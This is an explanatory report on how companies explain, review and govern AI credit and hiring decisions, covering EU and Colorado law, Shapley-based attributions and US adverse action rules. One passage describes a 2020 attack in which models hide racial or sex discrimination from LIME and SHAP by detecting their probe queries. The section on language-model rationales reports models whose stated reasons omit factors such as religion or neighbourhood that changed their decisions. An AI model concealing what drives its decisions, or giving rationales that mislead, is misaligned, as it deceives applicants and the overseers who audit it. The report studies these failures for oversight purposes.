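# Explainability, human review and internal governance in companies' high-stakes AI decisions

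## What companies must account for, and to whom

Banks, insurers, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a course of treatment or a job interview. The AI system is usually a statistical model trained on past cases. It takes in facts about a person and produces a score, ranking or recommendation, which the company acts on. These are consequential decisions, meaning they materially affect a person's access to credit, work, health care, insurance, housing or similar goods. Companies can answer for them in three main ways: by explaining the model's output, by having people review it, and by settling in advance who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and between the company and the model's supplier.

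A woman applies online for a car loan. The lender's software passes her income, debts and payment history to a scoring model bought from another firm. Her score falls below the lender's cut-off, and the lender sends a refusal the same afternoon. She wants to know why, and she may also wonder whether anyone at the lender looked at her file and could have decided otherwise. If the payment history included a stranger's unpaid bill, someone also has to answer for the mistake.

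The lender needs a way to explain the model's output, because it can't tell her why she was refused unless it can work out which facts lowered her score. Whether an employee could have changed the result depends on how the lender organises human review. The lender also needs internal governance, the rules by which a company assigns work, approval and blame, to settle who is responsible for a wrong refusal. That might be the loan officer, the manager who set the cut-off, the team that tested the model or the firm that sold it. A lender can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might send accurate reasons for a refusal that no employee has the power to reverse, or give a loan officer full power to reverse it but show the officer only the score.

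### Accountability and transparency

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers almost any kind of good conduct by the powerful. Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He had European public bodies in mind, but the definition also fits companies fairly well, since the actor can be an organisation and the forums include courts and supervisory agencies.

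The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, giving reasons if something went wrong. The forum then questions the actor, and may challenge the information or the conduct itself. Finally, the forum passes judgement. The lender, for example, might send a regulator the records of its refusals, answer questions about why applicants from one district are refused so often, and then accept a fine or an order to change the model.

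Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include the third stage, since reporting and debate might seem to be enough. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from handing over information with nothing at stake. A penalty doesn't have to follow in every case, and the forum doesn't have to impose it. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish an agency, but can expose it to a parliament that does. Similarly, the refused applicant cannot fine the lender, but she can take its letter to a regulator or a lawyer, and the letter is more useful to her if it contains something they can check.

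Transparency means making information available. A lender is being transparent when its website lists the kinds of data its model uses, and the list may help a regulator or journalist later. Publishing the list does not make the lender accountable, in Bovens's sense, because no particular forum has to examine it and the lender does not have to answer anyone's questions about it.

Bovens also separates accountability from control, a distinction that matters for human review. A loan officer who must approve every refusal before it takes effect is a control on the model. Her approval becomes part of an account only if she or the lender must later explain to someone how she reached it. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but it also shapes conduct in advance, because people who expect questions prepare for them. For example, a lender that expects a regulator's visit will keep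 the model's version number and the officer's notes.

### Explainability and interpretability

Computer science has a useful convention for distinguishing "interpretable" from "explainable" models, though many authors treat the words as synonyms. A model is interpretable if a person can directly follow how it gets from input to output. "Explainable" is broader and covers any model for which someone can give an understandable account of why it produced a particular output, even if that account comes from a separate procedure run afterwards.

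An old-fashioned credit scorecard is interpretable. Suppose a card gives 40 points for five years in the same job and 60 for a clean payment record, subtracts 30 for debts above two-fifths of income, and the lender approves anyone with 100. Our applicant has a steady job, a clean record and heavy debts, so she scores 40 + 60 − 30 = 70. Anyone with the card can redo the sum and see that the debts lowered her score by 30 points and that she would have passed without them.

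Many lenders now use models that add up the results of several hundred small decision trees, each a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. A person can read any one tree but cannot keep the whole sum in mind, so the lender runs a second calculation to estimate how much each input contributed to the score. The applicant's reasons come from this estimate, whereas a scorecard's reasons come directly from the calculation that produced the score. The estimate can be wrong or depend on choices the lender made in setting up the second calculation.

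Even a perfect explanation of a decision is only part of accounting for it. If a lender tells an applicant that her debts are too high relative to her income, she learns what lowered her score. But that explanation does not justify the weight the lender gives to debts or where it set the cut-off, and it does not excuse the lender if the figure for her debts was false. People made those choices and errors, and analysing the model's inputs will not settle whether they were acceptable.

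### The parties and what each needs to know

The refusal usually involves two companies: the vendor, which builds or sells the AI system, and the deploying company, here the lender, which uses it to make or support decisions about people. In the European Union's AI Act the vendor is a "provider" and the deploying company a "deployer", terms that the law firm Orrick explains as developers and users in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a statute on automated decisions, uses "developer" and "deployer". A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use does both jobs, but under the Colorado statute it is a developer only if it makes the model available to others.

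A company that deploys an AI system, such as a lender, needs to know what the system is for, what data it was trained on, and where it tends to fail. The Colorado statute requires the vendor to supply this information, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. A weakness is that the vendor may withhold trade secrets if it tells the lender it has done so, and the lender has to give the applicant details of the system and its data only if the vendor provided them.

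The employee who reviews a decision needs the applicant's file as well as the score, some idea of what drove the score, and the authority to override it. The affected person needs less technical detail than people often suppose. The woman with the car loan would have little use for the code, but it would help her to have a reason specific enough to dispute or act on, the facts about her that the lender relied on, and the name of someone who can reconsider the decision.

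Regulators look for patterns, so they need records of many decisions in a form that allows comparison. A single refusal reveals almost nothing about whether a lender turns down older applicants more often than younger ones with the same finances. In Colorado, both the vendor and the deploying company must keep compliance records for at least three years. In the EU, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can request AI Act documentation from the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act. That authority must get the documentation from the vendor or the deploying company if necessary.

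A court gets involved late and decides the narrower question of whether specific conduct broke a specific law and who was at fault. It needs evidence of what happened when the decision was made, including which version of the model was running. Vendors update their systems, so a lender that kept only the current version may be unable to reconstruct a loan refusal from two years earlier.

An actor faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which several forums examine the same conduct by their own criteria and may reach different verdicts. For example, a refusal letter can satisfy the rule on stating reasons and still be part of a discriminatory pattern. Forums face the problem of many hands, because so many people contributed to the result that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens lists four ways to handle this: holding responsible the organisation as a whole, its head,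 any member on behalf of all, or each person according to their own contribution. Courts and inspectors often choose the first because they then don't have to work out who did what. It also lets a refused applicant complain about the lender without knowing how it is organised. The lender must still trace the fault internally, which is difficult if nobody recorded beforehand who approved the model and who set the cut-off.

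### The law in December 2026

No single statute covers everything companies must account for and everyone they must answer to, so the table lists the main duties under four bodies of law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law, and a "high-risk" system is one in a category subject to the AI Act's strictest duties.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
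| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B | A lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, with or without AI | Send an adverse action notice, a statement of the specific reasons | In force |
| GDPR | A company makes a significant decision about a person solely by automated means | Give information about the logic involved; allow the person to contest the decision and obtain human intervention | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
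| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | A company supplies or uses AI for a listed purpose, such as credit scoring or recruitment | Vendor: manage risks, document the system, design it for human oversight. Deploying company: assign competent overseers, keep logs | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | AI is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device | Largely the same | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
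| Colorado SB 26-189 | An AI output materially influences a consequential decision | Give notice of the system's use; after an adverse outcome, describe its role and offer correction of data and human review | Applies from 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |

Laws differ in what triggers the duty. The American credit rule applies when a lender refuses credit, whatever technology it used. Colorado's statute applies if the score affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor, even if the lender's officers sign every refusal. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California regulations starting on the same day as Colorado's statute cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A lender with an attentive loan officer could therefore have to account for its AI to an applicant in Colorado but not under the California rules.

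#### The postponement of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with staggered starting dates. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are listed in Annex III, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for fraud detection. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but no later than 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing industry body. The European Parliament and Council instead set fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

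The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delays to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities, which could have raised the cost of compliance. If a vendor follows an official standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without one, the vendor must work out for itself what terms such as "human oversight" mean for a credit model.

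The delay covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of vendors and deploying companies. Older systems get a further concession. If a vendor first put a scoring model on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and until then the vendor may keep selling it to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders' models have no such deadline. Lenders often refit their models on new data, so when the rules apply to older models will depend largely on whether regulators treat a refit as a significant design change.

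#### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's broader 2024 AI statute never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the 2024 statute was due to start. The new statute drops the risk assessment programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explain in a client alert. It keeps notices and individual rights, so Colorado still requires explanation and human review but has given up much of its demand for internal governance.

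The statute covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but with large exceptions. Insurers covered by the state's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Health insurers and care providers covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the duties, except in employment decisions. A Colorado patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse a treatment will therefore mostly have to rely on other laws.

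The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it objected that the attorney general had made only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups jointly pressed for stronger rules.

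A lawsuit has also delayed enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the earlier statute, and the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing it. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge then barred penalties and investigations for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers replacement legislation from the same session, which includes SB 26-189. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described enforcement as suspended.

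Lawyers disagree about when xAI must file its request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives 11 June 2026 as the latest date. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal practice guide, gives 28 days after the attorney general completes the rules. The longer quotation from the order in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) supports the later date. If that reading is right and the attorney general completes the rules at the deadline, xAI has until late January 2027 to file, and the ruling will come after that. A lender that ignores a refused applicant's request for human review in the first weeks of January would break the statute, but the attorney general could not pursue it for that violation, and the statute gives the applicant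 no right to sue.

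## How a model's output is explained

When a lender builds or buys its model, it largely determines how it will explain refusals. It can restrict the model so that people can read it directly, or use a more complicated model and calculate the reasons afterwards, which practitioners call a post hoc explanation.

### Models that a person can read

A points-based scorecard is the most familiar restricted model, but lenders can restrict machine learning models too. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide the US nonprofit drafted with a working group of banks, describes using shallower decision trees, fewer inputs and limits on how many inputs can interact. Lenders can also impose a monotonic constraint, which lets predicted risk move in only one direction as an input rises. An extra missed payment can then never lower an applicant's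 predicted risk, so the lender can safely tell him that he has missed too many payments.

A monotonicity constraint makes a model less accurate where the true relationship changes direction. For example, people who hardly use credit tend to default more often than moderate users, and so do people close to their limits. A model that must treat more borrowing as riskier will underestimate the risk for people who hardly use credit, unless its developers add another input to capture it.

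Researchers disagree about whether the accuracy of complex models justifies the trouble of explaining them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read, because explanations added afterwards fail too often. Pratama and Tseng (2026) leave that dispute open in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, but they think complex credit models outperform logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards, by enough that lenders won't give them up. Their experiment suggests that the gains shrink as complexity grows. Using a public set of 32,581 loan applications, they combined four tree-based models with a neural network. Of 1,422 defaults, the combination missed only six fewer at their chosen cut-off than a well-tuned random forest, a simpler, single model made of decision trees.

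Readable models also leave some things unexplained. FinRegLab gives the example of a developer who has four similar measures of an applicant's highest card limit and keeps two. Anyone can read the weights on those two, but developers seldom document what they left out, and the weights don't show which underlying risk each measure stands for. Most lenders constrain their models somewhat and also use post hoc calculations.

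### Dividing a score among its inputs

A feature attribution divides a model's output for one person among the inputs that produced it. Lenders increasingly use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. In credit, it divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among the model's inputs.

For example, an applicant has run his credit cards close to their limits (high utilisation) and has a delinquency, meaning an overdue debt payment. The model estimates his risk of default at 0.50. The reference applicant, who has neither problem, has a risk of 0.05, which leaves a gap of 0.45 to explain. The lender then runs the model on two invented applicants. One has only high utilisation and gets 0.15, and the other has only the delinquency and gets 0.20.

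How much each problem adds depends on which one the lender adds first, so the Shapley value averages over the possible orders.

| Order of adding | Utilisation adds | Delinquency adds |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, then delinquency | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 |
| Delinquency, then utilisation | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The two averages sum to the 0.45 gap. The problems would have added 0.10 and 0.15 on their own. The other 0.20 arises only because he has both, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them.

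For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference applicant's. The second bracket is what input i adds to that set. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, both weights are ½, so the value for utilisation is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.20.

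The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a credit model whose inputs are sorted into six groups, so each comparison takes 64 runs. Thirty separate inputs would take more than a billion runs, so most software uses shortcuts or sampling.

### The choice of reference

Suppose the lender instead compares the man with a reference applicant who also has high utilisation and therefore a risk of 0.15. Utilisation is high for both, so its contribution is 0 and the delinquency accounts for the whole gap, 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. Utilisation's share of the explanation falls from nearly half to zero, although the model, the applicant and the formula are the same.

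Lenders usually average over a reference population, the group with which they compare an applicant's score. According to FinRegLab, much of the standard software draws this group at random from the data used to develop the model. Many lenders instead use approved applicants, because they want to explain a refusal, while some use everyone who applied. Others measure how far the applicant fell short of the best possible score, so they do not have to change the reference whenever they move the cut-off. The Shapley formula gives no grounds for preferring any of these methods.

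In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a reference close to the approval line, because a refused applicant wants to know why the lender approved others but not him, and the most relevant comparison is with those who only just passed. The published procedure they examine, from a US bank, allows such a reference but illustrates the method with a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every input.

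If our lender approves anyone with a risk of 0.18 or below, the problem-free reference applicant at 0.05 passes easily and the one with high utilisation at 0.15 only just passes. Shanklin and colleagues' argument therefore favours the second set of figures, 0 and 0.35. It's a good argument for explaining refusals, but the group of people who only just passed changes whenever the lender moves its cut-off or recalibrates the model, so two identical applicants could get different reasons a month apart.

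### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Without the delinquency, the man's risk would be 0.15 and the lender would approve him, but without the high utilisation it would be 0.20 and the lender would still refuse. The shortest counterfactual explanation therefore includes only the delinquency, even though the two problems look almost equally important in the first set of Shapley values (0.20 and 0.25).

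Both explanations are true. The Shapley values measure how much each problem contributed to the difference in risk between him and the reference applicant. The counterfactual explanation identifies which change would have got him the loan, so it depends on the cut-off. If the lender approved anyone with a risk of 0.25 or below, fixing either problem would be enough, but with a cut-off of 0.10 he would have to fix both. The Shapley values would stay the same unless the lender also changed the reference applicant.

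A loan applicant will probably care more about the counterfactual explanation, but it can be a poor guide to what he should do next. A delinquency can stay on a credit file for years, and the explanation doesn't mention his card balances, which raise his risk with or without the delinquency and which he could start paying down at once.

Explanations based on Shapley values can also omit the change that would lower an applicant's risk most. Shanklin and colleagues construct an example using log-odds, a scale of risk on which independent effects add up. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4, though neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a lender that reports the two largest contributions will name the delinquency and the inquiries. If a credit bureau had reported the utilisation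 figure wrongly, correcting it alone would remove the full 4, but the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking inputs by how much the output changes when each one is changed alone can miss inputs that matter. For example, a model might add a single penalty if either of two inputs is bad, and both might be bad for a given applicant. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither input appears to matter, even though they caused the penalty.

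### The calculations lenders use

Some companies at first explained a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs and explaining that one instead. The simpler model was linear, meaning that it adds a fixed amount for each input. FinRegLab says such proxy models can't accurately measure how much each input matters and that lenders shouldn't use them to produce reasons for refusals.

In the example of the man with two problems, a linear proxy fitted to the four risks with equal weight on each adds 0.20 for high utilisation in every case. For an applicant with high utilisation and no delinquency, the true effect is only 0.10. The proxy also puts that applicant's risk at 0.20, above the cut-off, while the real model puts it at 0.15, which is low enough for approval.

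The LIME method builds a proxy for one applicant at a time. It alters the applicant's data at random many times, runs the real model on each altered version, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. A local proxy can be more accurate than a global one, but it still handles inputs that act in combination poorly. FinRegLab reports that the use of LIME has declined.

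Many lenders have moved to SHAP, a free software library that computes or estimates Shapley values. For models made of many decision trees, they often choose interventional tree SHAP, which fills in missing inputs with values from the reference population and uses the structure of the trees to avoid running every combination. A neural network's output changes smoothly as its inputs change, so lenders can use Integrated Gradients. This method moves in a straight line from the reference applicant to the actual one and adds up how much each input contributes to the change in score along the way.

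Owen values are a variant of Shapley values for models with many similar inputs. Suppose that late payments on bank cards, late payments on store cards and high utilisation add 0.30 to a person's risk, but only when all three occur. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.10, so late payments account for 0.20 in total. If the lender had recorded all late payments as a single input, they would have split the 0.30 equally with utilisation and accounted for 0.15. Storing late payments in two columns therefore makes them look more important. Owen values prevent this by dividing the added risk among groups of inputs first and then within each group.

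Lenders often add up the Shapley values of related inputs before they write to an applicant. FinRegLab calls this step valid because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. That is true of the total, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that the Shapley value of a group treated as a single input generally differs from the sum of its members' values. A lender that adds them up should at least check whether the order of its main reasons would change if it calculated each group's value directly.

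### Where attributions go wrong

Correlated inputs can make SHAP values misleading even when the values are calculated exactly. To find out what income contributed, interventional SHAP may combine the applicant's income with another person's debts and debt-to-income ratio. The ratio then doesn't match the income and debts. The training data contained no such combination, so the model's output for it may mean very little. Some versions of SHAP instead fill in values that are typical given the inputs already known. This keeps the combinations realistic, but an input the model ignores can then get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses.

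Results also depend on technical settings. LIME needs a rule for how close an altered applicant is to the real one, and both LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP give noisy results if they use too few samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a test in which researchers grouped applicants' ages into bands before explaining a model. With a sampling version of SHAP, the banding changed the attributions more than rerunning the calculation did. With LIME, the effect was mostly smaller than the difference between runs. However, LIME's results varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, so the noise may have hidden a real effect.

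Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the methods' rankings of inputs typically had a correlation below 0.5. It argues that many such disagreements are to be expected because the methods calculate different quantities or use different references. A lender that gets conflicting explanations from two methods should first check whether both explain the same output against the same reference.

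Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern in their credit model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the rank correlation between their orderings was only 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The overlap is also only slightly more than chance would produce, because the model had 17 inputs and two random lists of ten would share about six. Income raised predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, which Pratama and Tseng treat as a sign of instability. But even a sound method could produce a near-even split, because a low income should raise risk relative to the reference and a high one should lower it.

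Testing an explanation for faithfulness doesn't always settle such disputes. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input, and Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted tests of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The sufficiency test keeps only the inputs an explanation names and measures how much of the model's score remains. The comprehensiveness test removes those inputs and measures how far the score falls.

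In their log-odds example, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests favour different explanations. The applicant's four problems add 9.5 in total. An explanation that names the delinquency and the inquiries does better on sufficiency, because those two alone preserve 5.5, while the delinquency and high utilisation preserve only 3. But naming the delinquency and high utilisation does better on comprehensiveness, because removing them takes off 7 rather than 5.5. The reduction is larger because the short credit history no longer has high utilisation to combine with. If a lender reports that its explanations passed a faithfulness test, it therefore also needs to say which test it used and why that test suits a refusal.

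A dishonest company can exploit these weaknesses. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex without LIME or SHAP revealing it. Both methods query a model with artificial combinations of inputs, and a second model can learn to recognise them. Their system used race or sex to judge real people and a harmless characteristic to judge the artificial cases, so the harmless one appeared in the explanations. The attack takes deliberate effort, and an inspector could expose it by running the system on pairs of realistic applicants who differ in only one respect. A lender can shape its explanations far more easily by choosing a convenient reference population, as the change in utilisation from 0.20 to 0 shows.

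### Checking explanations against the model

Defenders of post hoc methods reply that lenders can test a tool on their own model and keep it only if it works. FinRegLab cites its earlier study with Stanford University economists, which found that some but not all tools reliably identified the inputs that mattered to a model's predictions for individual applicants. Many SHAP-based tools did well. FinRegLab's guide reflects the experience of banks that already use these models and have an interest in regulators accepting them, but outsiders could repeat the test it describes.

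The lender takes a refused applicant and one of the reasons it would give him, such as recent missed payments. It replaces all his missed-payment figures with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant and runs the model again. His predicted risk should fall, and missed payments should rank lower among the reasons. The lender repeats this with other strong applicants and averages the results, then does the same for many refused applicants. Replacing related figures together, with a real person's values, avoids some of the impossible combinations that correlated inputs create.

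The lender can then try the same replacement on inputs that did not make the list. If replacing one of them improves the score more than replacing the listed inputs does, the ranking has left out a stronger reason. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, this step would catch the utilisation figure, because replacing it takes 4 off the score, while replacing either of the named inputs takes off 3 or less. It would not catch a penalty that applies when either of two inputs is bad, unless the lender replaced both together. FinRegLab accepts that the test can't fully establish what drove a score. But the test does answer the general criticism that post hoc explanations are guesswork, because it checks them against the model's behaviour.

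### Rationales written by language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write fluent explanations. A company might use one to put another model's attributions into words, and *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) finds them promising for that job. But when researchers asked them to rank what mattered in a credit model without giving them the attributions, their rankings only partly matched the real ones. The language models tended to name plausible credit factors whether or not the credit model relied on them.

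Giving a language model the attributions doesn't guarantee that its explanation will be accurate. Pratama and Tseng gave a very small model the four main drivers of one applicant's score, with the direction of each, and it described three factors that lowered his risk as raising it. This single case is weak evidence of how often current systems make the mistake, but it supports their advice to check the finished text against the attributions, which a simple program could do.

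Explanation is harder when a language model makes the decision itself and then gives its reasons. FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative AI to decide on credit because they doubt they can manage the risks, but researchers have tested it on lending and hiring. The model's rationale is more text that it generates, and nothing in how it generates that text ensures that the rationale matches the cause of the decision. A feature attribution, by contrast, is calculated by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Researchers can calculate attributions for language models too, and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this with SHAP on financial data to check the models' own explanations.

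*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a workable standard, under which a faithful rationale mentions a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. To apply it, researchers change one fact, run the model again, and check whether the answer changes and whether the new rationale mentions the fact. Early results were poor. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason step by step mentioned their use of a hint less than 20% of the time.

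In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic decisions for factors that influenced models but went unmentioned in their explanations. They gave seven models job, loan and university applications, and varied one characteristic at a time. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second.

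The unmentioned effects were small, mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and many other factors that influenced the models did appear in their rationales. Arcuschin and colleagues also searched specifically for unmentioned factors, so their results don't measure how often rationales are wrong in general. The results do show that a lender could read every rationale its system produced and still miss a preference that would matter a great deal across thousands of applicants.

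Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for rationales in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the observer predicts correctly 70% of the time without the rationale and 78% with it, the rationale has provided 8 of a possible 30 percentage points of improvement, or 27%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as heart disease and income, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. Rationales also helped more when the model that made the decision wrote them than when another model did, even a stronger one, which suggests that models have some usable information about themselves.

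Between 5% and 15% of the rationales, depending on the model, misled all five observers, which were also language models, into predicting wrongly. The rate was 7.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its rationale was that it should not actively intervene. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved.

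Larger models may explain their own answers better, though the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could name a change to the input that would reverse their own answer, and found that success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, but saw no clear trend among commercial ones. Both results could hold, since naming one change that reverses an answer is a narrower task than explaining how the model decides.

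A model can also give unequal reasons for equal decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications, with the applicant's finances unchanged. One version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and the other replaced it with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons by state and ethnic group.

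The models had to choose from nine standard reasons that did not include the neighbourhood, so they could hardly have disclosed its influence except under "other". A lender that gives its system a fixed list of financial reasons would create the same difficulty. The researchers also stated the minority share of the population outright, which makes the test somewhat artificial. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help, and in some conditions it widened the gaps.

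Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that translate a language model's internal activity into readable descriptions, a possible alternative to relying on the model's rationale. None of the tools made another AI system better at predicting whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

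Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can change a fact in the input and see whether the output changes. A company that has to explain a decision can currently rely on this test more than on asking the model for its reasons. The company needs to run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per version. The company also has to think of the right facts to change. For example, the test will not show that the neighbourhood mattered if nobody alters it.

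## Reasons given to people refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning to score applicants. The duty has hardly changed, so a lender whose model adds up several hundred decision trees must still explain a refusal in about four short, accurate reasons.

### What a lender must tell the applicant

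Lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans them from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress added the requirement in 1976. Legislators argued that lenders would avoid discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions", according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. They also expected refused applicants to learn how their credit was deficient. FinRegLab adds that applicants can use the reasons to spot errors in the data.

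Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the loan, the applicant is entitled to the specific reasons in an adverse action notice. The lender can include the reasons in its first letter, or it can leave them out and tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to answer.

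The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the notice to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just tell the applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on the rule, requires each reason to describe a factor that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

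Lenders must tell an applicant which factors counted against her, but they don't have to explain how or why. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. It can give "age of automobile" even if the applicant doesn't see how her car's age relates to repaying a loan.

When a lender uses both a scoring model and a loan officer, the reasons must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the applicant passes the scoring model and an officer then refuses her, the notice must give the officer's reasons. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer decides against her, the notice must give reasons from both the scoring and the officer's assessment. A lender that automatically refuses applicants because of a single factor, such as a recent bankruptcy, must name that factor.

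The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender refuses someone credit partly because of a credit report. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports*, the lender must notify the applicant and disclose the credit score it used. It must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

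Listing the key factors behind a credit bureau's score doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the lender may have refused the applicant for other reasons. For example, the bureau might have lowered her score for having only new accounts, while the lender refused her because of her income, which the score did not include.

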